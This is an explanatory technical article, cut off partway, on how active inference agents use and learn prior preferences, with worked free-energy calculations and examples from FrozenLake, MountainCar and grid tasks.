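# How active inference agents learn their prior preferences, from demonstrations, from feedback and without reward

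## How an active inference agent uses prior preferences

Active inference is a theory of perception and behaviour that began in neuroscience and is now also used by engineers to build artificial agents. It treats perceiving, learning and acting as forms of Bayesian inference, in which an agent revises probabilities as evidence comes in. In reinforcement learning, the more familiar way to build such agents, the environment returns a number called a reward after each step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. An active inference agent instead has a prior preference, which is a probability distribution over the observations it is meant to bring about. It plans its actions so that its future observations will match that distribution, and needs no separate reward.

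Designers usually write the prior preference by hand. Researchers have also tried to have the agent learn it from an expert's demonstrations, from a known goal or a user's feedback, or from its own experience without reward. Each method changes one term in a larger calculation, so how a learned preference affects behaviour depends on the rest of that calculation.

### The generative model

An agent can seldom observe the state of the world directly. A robot, for instance, has to infer where objects are from camera images. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic account of how these hidden states change and produce observations, and it can be wrong. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with three parts: the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action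 (the transitions), and the probability of each observation given the state (the likelihood). Multiplying these along a sequence of steps gives the joint probability of any history of observations and states, P(o, s).

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, use a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole. Their lake is a three-by-three grid. The frisbee is on square 8 and the hole on square 6, or the other way round, so there are 18 possible hidden states, one for each combination of nine locations and two layouts. At each step the agent observes its own square and a score, which is positive at the frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral everywhere else. The agent always knows where it is, but it can learn the layout only by visiting square 6 or square 8.

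### Surprise and variational free energy

An agent with a model can measure how improbable an observation o is by calculating its surprise, −log P(o). With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats, so an observation of probability 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22 nats and one of probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30 nats. Active inference starts from the premise that an agent that persists in a changing environment must keep its surprise low on average, much as an animal keeps its temperature and blood sugar within the range it can survive. However, P(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced o, and in longer tasks over every sequence of states and actions, so it soon has too many terms to compute.

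Variational free energy gets round the sum. The agent keeps an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state and computes

F = E( log Q(s) − log P(o, s) ) = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) ) − log P(o),

where E is the average under Q. The first expression uses only quantities that the agent has. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. F therefore never falls below the surprise, and it equals the surprise when Q is the exact posterior P(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose that the hidden state has two equally likely values, and that the agent makes an observation with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The surprise is −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If the agent leaves its belief at (0.5, 0.5), F is 1.20. As the belief moves to (0.9, 0.1), F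 falls to 0.69 and can fall no further. In active inference, this descent is perception.

### Expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns observations the agent has already made, while planning concerns future observations, which depend on what the agent does. In active inference, a policy is a candidate sequence of actions (in reinforcement learning the word usually means a mapping from states to actions). For each policy π, the agent uses its generative model to predict the states Q(s|π) and observations Q(o|π) that would follow. It then scores the policy by its expected free energy, G(π), where lower is better.

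Two changes turn F into G. The average now runs over predicted observations as well as states, and the model against which the agent checks its predictions now contains the prior preference P(o|C), where C is the conventional label for what the agent prefers. For a single future step, one way to arrange the result is

G(π) = KL( Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C) ) + E( H( P(o|s) ) ).

The first term, the risk, is the divergence between what the agent predicts under the policy and what it prefers. The second term is the ambiguity. H is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution, so ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that avoids ambiguity to someone who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can see at a glance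 whether the keys are there.

The same quantity also splits another way:

G(π) = − E( log P(o|C) ) − E( KL( Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π) ) ).

The first average measures how probable the predicted observations are under the preference. This is preference satisfaction, often called extrinsic value in the literature. The second is epistemic value, which measures how far the agent expects an observation to shift its belief about the hidden state. Both carry a minus sign, so a policy scores well if it leads to preferred observations, if it is informative, or both. The two arrangements are equivalent because epistemic value is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. For a policy of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. If the agent is also unsure of the model's probabilities, the score includes further terms that favor policies expected to help it learn them.

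FrozenLake illustrates what each part contributes. Before the agent first visits square 6 or 8, it can learn the layout equally well from either, since finding the hole also reveals where the frisbee is. Sajid and colleagues tested an agent with no preferences, guided only by epistemic value. It ended at the frisbee about half the time and in the hole about half the time, and averaged 50.03 out of 100. An otherwise identical agent that preferred the positive score averaged 99.88. Once the first agent knew the layout, it had nothing left to learn and no goal to guide its behaviour.

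A designer can place the preference on hidden states instead of observations. The risk then compares predicted states with preferred states, and it equals the risk over observations plus a divergence that is never negative. Da Costa and colleagues, in their synthesis of the discrete theory, treat this divergence as close to zero. They recommend preferences over observations when the agent is still working out what states there are.

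The formula for G is to some extent a choice. Its defenders argue that an agent that minimises free energy must believe it will pick policies with low expected free energy, but Sajid and colleagues concede that this argument does not determine how to construct expected free energy. Beren Millidge and co-workers have proposed an alternative that subtracts the ambiguity, and agents that follow it do not seek information. In response, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues derive the formula from physical assumptions, chiefly that an agent responds deterministically to its surroundings. Even if the derivation is sound, it does not specify which preferences an engineer should give a particular machine.

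### From scores to actions

The agent turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

P(π) = exp( −γ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −γ G(π′) ),

where the sum runs over all the policies π′ that the agent considers. The number γ is a precision. When γ is large, nearly all the probability goes to the policy with the lowest expected free energy; when it is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random. Many implementations also subtract each policy's variational free energy inside the exponential, so that a policy which fits the observations so far gains weight. To pick its next action, the agent commonly adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with each action and takes the action with the largest total. It then observes the result and plans again.

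An example with three possible observations shows the arithmetic. Let the preference be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and let every state reveal itself fully in an observation, so that ambiguity is zero and G is the risk alone. Policy A predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its risk is

0.7 log(0.7/0.8) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.045.

Policy B predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which puts most of the probability on an observation the agent disfavours, and its risk is about 1.456. With γ equal to 1, the softmax gives policy A a probability of about 0.80 and policy B about 0.20. Doubling γ raises policy A's probability to 0.94.

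If the agent knows nothing about a policy, it predicts each observation with probability one third. The risk of that policy is 0.511, far below that of B, because a vague prediction is closer to a peaked preference than a confident prediction of an observation the agent doesn't prefer. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) reports this effect in simulated agents that had to cross a small grid. Some policies that never reached the goal received a low risk only because the agents had rarely tried them. The effect pushes an agent to explore, which may help it, but a low risk doesn't prove that a policy leads to what the agent prefers.

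### Preferences and rewards

Because an active inference agent's preferences are written as a probability distribution, the agent plans as if it expected to get what it wants. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias in the model, and they define a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution.

Designers often start from utilities and convert them into probabilities with a softmax. In FrozenLake, Sajid and colleagues gave the positive score a log preference of +4 nats and the negative score −4. The +4 can't itself be the logarithm of a probability, since that probability would be about 55. Only the differences between log preferences matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels when the softmax divides by the total. The gap of 8 nats makes the agent expect the goal e⁸ times, or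 about 2,981 times, as strongly as the hole. If the neutral score has a log preference of 0, the probabilities are about 0.982 for positive, 0.018 for neutral and 0.0003 for negative.

A log preference is in this sense a reward, defined up to an additive constant. When Sajid and colleagues converted rewards of +100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole into preferences, their active inference agent averaged 99.52, and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with the original rewards averaged 99.77. They insist that the two still differ in principle, because a reward comes from the environment and a preference belongs to the agent, so two agents in the same environment may prefer different things.

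Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make the correspondence exact. Take any reward function R over states and define the preference as a Boltzmann distribution, a form that comes from statistical physics:

C(s) ∝ exp( βR(s) ), so that log C(s) = βR(s) + constant.

The positive number β sets how strongly the agent favours high reward. As β grows without limit, the preference concentrates on the states with the highest reward, and the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy provably also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one that keeps the most options open. The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers states exactly. The standard procedure for choosing actions is optimal only when the agent plans a single step ahead, because it judges a first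 action partly by later actions that the agent would not choose. A recursive variant, sophisticated inference, corrects this for any finite number of steps.

For ordinary values of β, matching a distribution and maximising reward can favour different policies. Under the earlier preference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a reward maximiser would choose a policy that is certain to produce the first observation. But that policy has a risk of 0.223, which is worse than policy A's 0.045, because A comes nearer to the preferred proportions. Doubling β sharpens the preference to about (0.970, 0.015, 0.015) and reverses the order, giving the certain policy a risk of 0.031 and policy A a risk of 0.477. The choice of policy can therefore depend on how peaked the preference is, even when the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

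### Uncertain probabilities and the Dirichlet distribution

An agent learning a list of probabilities usually represents its uncertainty about them with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such lists that has one positive number, or count, for each category. The expected probability of a category is its count divided by the total. Each time the agent observes a category, it adds one to that count, and the result is again a Dirichlet distribution. Starting from (1, 1, 1), four observations of the first category and one of the second give (5, 2, 1), and expected probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Starting from (100, 100, 100), the same five observations give about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so large counts represent firm beliefs. Active inference agents commonly learn their likelihoods and transitions in this way, and the same counts can represent a preference. Other preferences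 stay fixed whatever the agent experiences. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues give the example of people's inborn preference for a body temperature of about 37°C, which the theory represents as an infinitely firm prior.

### Why the distribution is hard to write by hand

Animals come with such preferences, but someone has to supply them for artificial agents. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) call this task "problematic" in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of active inference with neural networks. Torresan and colleagues compare it to designing a reward function and say the literature has given it "hardly any attention". The designer must decide how sharply to concentrate the probability on a goal and whether the goal should change from step to step.

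An agent can fail at a task if its preferences are accurate but leave out the task's purpose. In one FrozenLake test, Sajid and colleagues specified only that the hole was bad and left the frisbee neutral. The agent had no reason to visit either of the two squares where the hole might be, so it wandered elsewhere until the 15-step limit and scored zero. The reinforcement learning agents did the same with the equivalent reward.

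The strength of a preference is as awkward to set as its content. In *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark modelled on the video game Pong, the preference is a bell curve over the observation channel that signals a collision, with its peak at 1. The designer still has to choose the variance. If the signal is 0 for a miss, a hit is preferred by half a nat when the variance is 1 and by 50 nats when it is 0.01. Epistemic value is also measured in nats and enters the same sum, so in an agent that uses the full expected free energy, the variance also determines how much the agent will explore.

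Prior preferences are harder to specify when the agent observes the world through a camera. A designer can use an image of the goal as the preferred observation, but Mazzaglia and colleagues report that implementations rarely do this because high-dimensional observations are hard to match. Models that score images pixel by pixel can miss a small object that matters and capture irrelevant detail, such as the texture of a wall. Defining preferences over the agent's internal states avoids matching pixels, but the designer then needs to know both the model and the preferred states in advance. Reusing a reward function from an existing environment works where a good one already exists. Sajid and colleagues add that preferences may change over time, that a designer may be unable to tell the relevant outcomes apart, and that sometimes nobody knows the domain well enough to specify preferences.

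## What it means for an agent to learn its preferences

When a designer can't write the prior preference by hand, the agent may be able to learn it. An agent learns its preferences when data change the parameters of its preference distribution, P(o|C). These parameters, such as a set of Dirichlet counts, determine how probable each observation is under that distribution. Suppose an agent starts with counts of (1, 1) for red and green, and so prefers them equally. It then watches a demonstration with two reds and six greens, and adds one to the matching count for each observation. The counts become (3, 7), the preference becomes (0.3, 0.7), and the agent uses the new distribution to plan from then on.

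An experimenter can test for preference learning by comparing the risk of each policy before and after the agent receives the data, while holding the predictions Q(o|π) fixed. If the risk of every policy stays the same, the agent learned something other than preferences. An experimenter can also isolate preference learning by freezing the rest of the agent. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) did this in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* with an agent called Pepper, whose neural networks stayed fixed while its preferences changed.

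### Changes that resemble preference learning

An agent can change how it pursues its goal without changing its preferences. In one version of FrozenLake, Sajid and colleagues swapped the frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes. The active inference agent failed after each swap, then recovered within an episode. It averaged 98.90 out of 100, while the Bayesian reinforcement learning agent averaged 64.39 because it first had to outweigh the evidence it had built up for the old layout. The active inference agent revised its belief about where the frisbee was, but its preference for the positive score did not change.

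The same distinction applies when an agent learns its whole world model. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that learns to play simple video games within 10,000 steps. The agent divides each image into objects, learns how they move, and learns to predict the next reward from features such as an object's type, its distance from the nearest other object and the action taken. If the agent finds out that hitting a ball earns a point, it has learned a fact about the game, not a preference, because it still prefers points as much as it did before.

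Habits are harder to distinguish from preferences, because both make an agent favour some policies over others. A habit is a prior over actions or policies that the agent builds up from its past behaviour. It enters the softmax as an extra factor E(π), so a policy's probability is proportional to E(π) exp(−γG(π)). In the earlier example with three observations, the agent chose policy A over policy B with probability 0.80. If habit gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9, the agent chooses B with probability 0.69, although B still scores far worse against the preference.

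Preferences and habits lead to different behaviour when actions begin to have different results. If someone swaps the buttons on a drinks machine, an agent that prefers coffee will press the other button once it has noticed the change, while an agent acting from habit will keep pressing the old one. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe a form of habit in which a neural network maps states to actions, and the agent trains it on expected free energy to avoid a long search. They warn that such habits may not be enough in environments with many rare and unexpected events.

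Preferences can also vary from moment to moment without any learning. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, simulated an agent that had to find food and water on a six-by-six grid. Its hunger and thirst levels fell once it stopped eating and drinking, and it lost oxygen whenever it entered the water. It had to infer all three levels from noisy bodily signals. Outside emergencies, the agent subtracted its estimates of the hunger and thirst levels from 15 and used the results as its log preferences for food and water. With an estimated hunger level of 8 and thirst level of 3, food scores 7 and water scores 12, so the agent prefers water about 148 times as strongly, and swapping the two levels reverses the preference.

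This agent learns nothing about what to prefer, because the formula for its preferences never changes. When its estimates of its bodily state return to the same levels, its preferences return to the same values, whatever has happened in between. The definition of preference learning therefore has to treat the believed bodily state as an input to the preference, and the constants in the formula as its parameters.

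Reweighting still affected survival and learning. On 11 layouts of the grid, agents with fixed preferences survived for 56% of an episode on average and agents with reweighted preferences for 67%, but the difference was too uncertain to establish a benefit. Sharpening the signal for the most urgent need, at the expense of the others, raised survival to 83%, and the two mechanisms together raised it to 94%. Over 72 further layouts, reweighting increased survival by an average of 8 percentage points across agents with and without the sharper signal, though it didn't help on the hardest layouts.

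The agents were also learning how their signals related to their bodily state. Preferences play no part in that update, but agents with reweighted preferences experienced a narrower range of hunger, thirst and oxygen levels. Their model of the body was worse overall but slightly better for the levels they had experienced. So preferences can affect what an agent learns about the world even if it never learns the preferences themselves.

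In work on language models, "preference learning" usually means training a model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a score r to their choices, with the predicted probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B given by 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores one point higher, this probability is about 0.73. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Alternatively, they skip the score and train the model directly on the comparisons. For this to count as preference learning in the active inference sense, an agent would have to turn the scores into a distribution over outcomes and plan to bring those outcomes about.

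### When reward is one of the observations

The distinction is easiest to miss when the agent observes reward as it observes anything else. In an appendix to their paper on reward maximisation, Da Costa and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the designer gives certain observations a high preference and the agent learns which states produce them. The agent keeps Dirichlet counts for the likelihood. At the end of each episode, it adds to the count for each pairing of state and observation in proportion to how strongly it believes it was in that state.

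Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers, each of which produces a win or a loss, and its preference is fixed at 0.9 for a win and 0.1 for a loss. The agent starts with counts of (1, 1) for each lever, so it predicts a win half the time and both levers have a risk of 0.511. It then pulls each lever ten times. The left lever wins eight times and the right lever twice, which gives counts of (9, 3) and (3, 9). The left lever's risk falls to 0.092 and the right lever's rises to 1.191.

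Da Costa and colleagues call this reward learning, and the agent has learned where to find reward, but its preference is still (0.9, 0.1). It favours the left lever only as a means to a win, and would stop choosing it if enough further pulls showed that it no longer led to wins. The same is true if the designer fixes the likelihood and the agent learns which actions lead to rewarding states. In either case, if the agent misjudges which state it was in, it adds to the wrong counts and may later look for reward where there is none. An observer might mistake this false belief for an odd preference. To learn a preference, the agent would have to add its wins and losses to the counts behind P(o|C).

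### What "reward-free" can mean

Researchers also use "reward-free" in several ways. In reinforcement learning, it often describes exploration before the agent receives a reward function. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) sets out a two-phase procedure. The agent first explores, recording the states it visits and the actions it takes. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, and must use its records to compute a nearly optimal policy, which here means a mapping from states to actions. The records must be good enough to do this for any reward function, even one an adversary designed.

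Their algorithm takes each state in turn and sets an artificial reward for reaching it, so that the agent learns to visit every state that isn't too hard to reach. They prove that if there are S states, preparing for all possible rewards takes about S times as much data as learning with a single known reward. After exploring, the agent has a good model of the environment but no goal of its own, so someone else still has to provide one.

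An agent can also act on information gain alone, as the FrozenLake agent with no preferences did. Its preference distribution was flat, and experience could not change it. Its average score stayed at about 50 even when Sajid and colleagues swapped the frisbee and the hole.

In reward-free preference learning, an agent acquires preferences as it interacts with its environment, without any signal that marks outcomes as good or bad. Sajid and colleagues propose that the agent can learn which outcomes it is able to achieve, and that these outcomes become its preferences. If the environment provides what a reinforcement learning agent would treat as reward, this agent treats it as another observation.

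### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

A method that learns a preference also determines how sharply the preference concentrates probability and whether it changes between time steps. Torresan and colleagues tested the effects of these two properties using preferences they set by hand. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which square they were on but had to learn where each action would take them. Each episode had five time steps, so the agents made four moves and had 256 possible policies. Only six of these reach the goal, each by moving right twice and down twice in some order.

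A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square. A soft preference spread it over the grid, with more on squares closer to the goal. Torresan and colleagues gave some agents a single preference for the whole episode. They gave others a different preference at each time step, a technique called goal shaping, so that a series of intermediate goals led them along one route. They ran 10 agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes each.

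With hard intermediate goals, every agent succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft intermediate goals, the agents took longer to find a route, and some still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth. Each move in this grid has only one possible result, so no policy can produce the spread across squares that a soft preference describes. The risks of good and bad policies all settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between them.

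Agents without intermediate goals learned more slowly. Their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most episodes at least 60% of them reached the goal. Those with soft preferences spent 15% of their time on the goal square, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2%. The maximum is 20%, because an agent can't arrive before the last of the five time steps, so they succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes, respectively. With 10 agents of each kind, the difference is weak evidence that soft preferences work better.

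The most successful agents learned less about the grid, because they kept to one route. Agents without intermediate goals discovered all six routes and built a more complete model of what each action does. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if an obstacle blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

### Why the risk term can favour unfamiliar policies

The agents without intermediate goals sometimes gave up a policy that worked for one that didn't. This is the effect noted earlier, in which a rarely tried policy receives a low risk because the agent's predictions about it are vague. With P*(s) as the preference over squares, the risk at one step is

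KL( Q(s|π) ‖ P*(s) ) = − H( Q(s|π) ) − E( log P*(s) ).

The first term is the entropy of the prediction with a minus sign, so it falls as the prediction becomes vaguer.

Suppose a hard preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent is certain it will be on a particular one of those eight squares, the risk for that step is 4.61 nats. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is 1.91. Without intermediate goals, the same preference applies at every step. A familiar policy that reaches the goal on the fourth move has a risk of 4.61 nats on each of the first three moves and 0.08 on the last, a total of 13.9. A policy whose results the agent can't predict at all has a total risk of only 7.6, so it scores better than the familiar policy, which is known to work. If each step has its own hard goal, the familiar policy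 meets all four and its total risk is only 0.33.

An agent can therefore have the right preference and still choose badly if its world model is poor. In the grid, two other parts of the calculation limited the effect of a poor model. Policies with uncertain results had a higher variational free energy, which made them less probable. The agents also chose the action with the largest total probability across policies, so the six successful policies could together outweigh an unfamiliar one. Some of the failing policies became less probable from about episode 160, once agents had tried them and learned where they led.

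### Where a preference can come from

Torresan and colleagues fixed these preferences in advance and left learning them to future work. An agent can learn them from an expert who demonstrates the task. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) takes this approach and relates it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. If the designer knows only the final goal, the agent can use it to learn how desirable the states on the way there are. It can also learn from feedback that a user gives as it acts. Without an expert, goal or feedback, the agent can still learn from its own history. Pepper, for example, counts the states or outcomes it has experienced and uses the counts as its preferences.

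## Learning preferences from an expert's demonstrations

An agent can learn what to aim for from the states that occur when an expert performs a task well. Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, turned such states into a prior preference for MountainCar. In this standard test problem, a car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the left-hand hill and gain speed on the way down. Their version was harder than usual because the agent received only a noisy reading of the car's position and had to infer its velocity.

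The agent first learned a world model from random driving. The random driver chose a throttle setting between full left and full right, and repeated its last choice 90% of the time so that the car would cover some ground. By minimising variational free energy on this data, the agent learned to summarise the car's situation in eight numbers and to predict how they would change. These numbers had no assigned meaning, so a designer could hardly have written a preference over them by hand. Çatal and colleagues drove the car up the hill themselves five times, each from a different starting position. From these drives they extracted a preferred distribution of states for each time step.

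The distribution was wide early and narrow at the end, when the car stood on the hilltop in every drive. The agent could therefore vary its approach with little penalty, but had to finish where the expert did. Çatal and colleagues compare this to a sparse reward for arriving at the top.

To plan, the agent sampled random sequences of actions, predicted where each would lead, and calculated its expected free energy. Sequences that reached the hilltop had the lowest expected free energy. Çatal and colleagues then trained a separate network to choose actions directly by minimising expected free energy at every time step. They report that this network reached the top from any starting position, which they illustrated with sample drives, but they gave no success rates.

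Torresan and colleagues later wrote a series of intermediate goals by hand, whereas here the expert supplied them. Both kinds of preference depend on the time step, so an agent that falls 20 steps behind the expert will still be compared with the states preferred for the current step. Shin and colleagues removed this dependence in a method they call prior preference learning, posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. They made the preference depend on the agent's current observation, and rewrote expected free energy so that a reinforcement learning algorithm could minimise it.

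### Expected free energy as a Bellman equation

An agent that scores whole sequences of actions soon has too many to consider. With three possible actions and 100 time steps, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences. Reinforcement learning avoids this by storing a value for each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. This value equals the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows, a relation called the Bellman equation.

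Expected free energy can take the same form. Let G(s, a) be the expected free energy of taking action a in state s, and let g(s, a) be the part that belongs to the next time step alone. Suppose that the agent chooses its later actions by a rule φ(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The total is then the first step plus the average of everything that follows:

G(s, a) = g(s, a) + E( Σ φ(a′|s′) G(s′, a′) ),

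where the sum runs over the next actions a′ and the average over the next states s′ that the model predicts. If the agent will always take the best action available, the sum reduces to its smallest term:

G*(s, a) = g(s, a) + E( min G*(s′, a′) ).

Now reverse the signs. With r = −g as the reward and V = −G* as the value, the equation becomes

V(s, a) = r(s, a) + E( max V(s′, a′) ),

which is the Bellman equation for the best possible behaviour. Shin and colleagues conclude that expected free energy can be treated as a negative value function.

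This lets the agent adapt its later actions to what happens. Suppose the agent's prior preferences assign probability 0.9 to reaching a goal and 0.1 to missing it, and the agent can choose between two first moves. The risky move leads to place X or place Y with equal probability, and the agent must then go left from X or right from Y to reach the goal. The safe move leads to a place from which the agent reaches the goal 70% of the time.

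An agent that fixes both moves in advance will guess wrong half the time after the risky move. Counting only preference satisfaction at the end, the risky route scores 1.20 nats and the safe one 0.76, where lower is better, so the agent chooses the safe route. In the recursive version, the agent sees where it has landed before it moves again, so the risky route is certain to succeed and scores only 0.11 nats.

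The two versions also count uncertainty differently. Suppose an agent reaches X or Y by chance and then stays there. An agent that scores a fixed sequence is as unsure at the second step as at the first, and each prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A recursive agent scores the second step given the result of the first, so that step's entropy is zero. The two agents can therefore rank the same actions differently even if they share a model and a preference.

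*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) also makes expected free energy recursive, as Shin and colleagues did. Its scheme searches a tree of future actions and observations. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this scheme can maximise reward over any finite number of steps. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) covers the case with no final step, in which later steps count for progressively less. When each action has only one possible result, the recursion is the Bellman equation with the log preference as the reward.

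### The reward at each step

The recursion still needs a one-step score. When the agent moves from observation o to observation o′, prior preference learning gives it the reward

r = log P(o′|o, C) + KL( Q(s′|o′) ‖ Q(s′) ).

The first term is the log preference for the new observation, given the previous one. The second, the epistemic term, is the shift in the agent's belief about the new state from Q(s′) to Q(s′|o′). The average of this reward over the observations the agent predicts is the negative expected free energy of one step.

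Adding a constant to every log preference makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but it matters if the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends. In CartPole, for example, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, and the episode ends if the pole falls. If every step scores −2 nats, an agent that balances the pole for 200 steps totals −400, while one that drops it after 10 steps totals −20 and appears to have done better.

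With continuous observations, the constant depends partly on the unit of measurement. A probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. The log density at the peak of a bell curve is −0.92 when the standard deviation is 1 and 1.38 when it is 0.1. Recording a distance in metres instead of centimetres adds 4.6 nats to the reward at every step. If the rewards are positive, an agent in MountainCar could gain by delaying its arrival at the hilltop. So even when an expert supplies the preference, the designer has to choose the constant or give the end of an episode its own value.

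### Global and local preferences

The simplest preference for MountainCar is a single distribution centred on the hilltop, which the agent applies at every step. Shin and colleagues call this a global preference. It describes the goal correctly but penalises the car for backing away from the hilltop.

Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*. They drove the car to the top by hand, took the agent's inferred state at the end, and centred a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on it. The agent planned 90 steps ahead and could switch between full left and full right every 30 steps, which gave it eight plans to compare. Even when the car always started at rest and the agent could predict its motion well, the plan with the lowest risk began by driving right, because reaching the top later did not make up for the steps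 spent moving away from it.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the hilltop is at position 0.5, the bottom of the valley is at −0.5, and the preference has a standard deviation of 0.5. The drive is scored once per block of time, and all blocks are the same length. A car that pushes right and stalls at −0.3 loses 1.28 nats per block compared with a car at the top, or 3.84 nats over three blocks. A car that backs up to −1.0, then passes −0.2 and reaches the top in the third block loses 4.5, 0.98 and 0 nats, a total of 5.48, so the car that stalls has the better score.

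If both cars continue for two more blocks, the ranking reverses. The stalled car has lost 6.40 nats, while the car at the top has still lost only 5.48. So a global preference doesn't make the task impossible for an agent that plans far enough ahead and keeps earning the score for being at the top. But an agent that is still learning has to find the hilltop before it can value being there, and until then the preference penalises the one manoeuvre that would reach it.

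Çatal and colleagues corrected their agent's behaviour by giving uncertainty ten times its normal weight. The agent then chose to back up first, because this safer route also happened to have the more predictable outcome. The preference itself was no better than before. They also warn that a wide bell curve can make neighbouring states attractive enough for the agent to stop short of the goal.

Shin and colleagues changed the preference instead. A local preference, P(o′|o, C), describes which observation should come next, given the current one. The agent learns it from pairs of successive observations in the expert's trajectories. When the expert's car is at −0.5 and rolling left, its next position might be −0.52. With a local preference centred on −0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent receives no penalty for continuing left to that position and a penalty of 2 nats for ending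 the step at −0.50. The agent now scores best when it backs away where the expert would have, and when it drives right once it has enough speed.

For this to work, an observation must be enough to determine what the expert would do next. The expert passes −0.5 in both directions. In the standard MountainCar, the agent observes velocity as well as position, so it can tell the directions apart. If it saw only the position, as in Çatal and colleagues' version, half of the expert's next positions might be −0.52 and half −0.48. A single bell curve fitted to both would be centred at −0.50, so the agent would prefer to stay where it was. To avoid this, it would need some memory of earlier observations, or a preference over inferred states.

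*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives general conditions under which a recursion like this is valid. One condition is that the total score must be built up from scores for each step, and each step's score must depend on the past only through a summary that the agent can keep up to date. For a local preference, the current observation is a sufficient summary. The preference that Çatal and colleagues extracted from their five drives also meets this condition if the agent includes the time step in the summary.

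### The algorithm

Prior preference learning begins with pairs of successive observations from the expert. The agent fits a model that takes the first observation of each pair and assigns a high probability to the second. The agent doesn't need to know which actions the expert took, because the preference concerns only what the expert observed. Fitting this model is what changes the agent's preference, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own actions.

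The agent then has to learn how to bring about the preferred observations. It acts in the environment and records each observation, the action it took and the observation that followed. From these records it learns to predict the results of its actions, which it needs for the epistemic term. It also scores each recorded step with the learned preference, without using the environment's reward.

The agent adds up the scores over time using a technique that *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) introduced to active inference. A neural network estimates G(s, a) for each state and action. After each step, the agent forms a second estimate by adding the score it has just calculated to the network's estimate for the next state, then adjusts the network to bring the two estimates closer together. Suppose the network estimates 4.0 nats for an action. The agent takes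 the action and receives a reward of −0.4, and the network's lowest estimate for an action in the next state is 3.0. The second estimate is 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.4, so the agent adjusts the network to lower its estimate from 4.0 towards 3.4.

Repeating this carries information from later steps to earlier ones, and the agent never has to list whole sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate values in the same way, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can be unstable because the network learns from its own estimates. Millidge used two standard remedies: he trained the network on random samples of stored past steps and calculated the second estimate with an older copy of the network.

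Millidge's agent used the environment's reward as its log preference. Shin and colleagues replaced that reward with the expert's preference and used reinforcement learning for the rest of the problem. They argue that their approach avoids the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Experiments on three control problems

Shin and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on MountainCar, CartPole and Acrobot, with 5,000 pairs of expert observations and 50 runs. These were small problems that researchers used to check whether a new algorithm worked at all. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a hanging, two-jointed pendulum upwards. As Millidge notes, random actions rarely succeed, so an agent that relies on the environment's reward may go a long time without a sign of progress.

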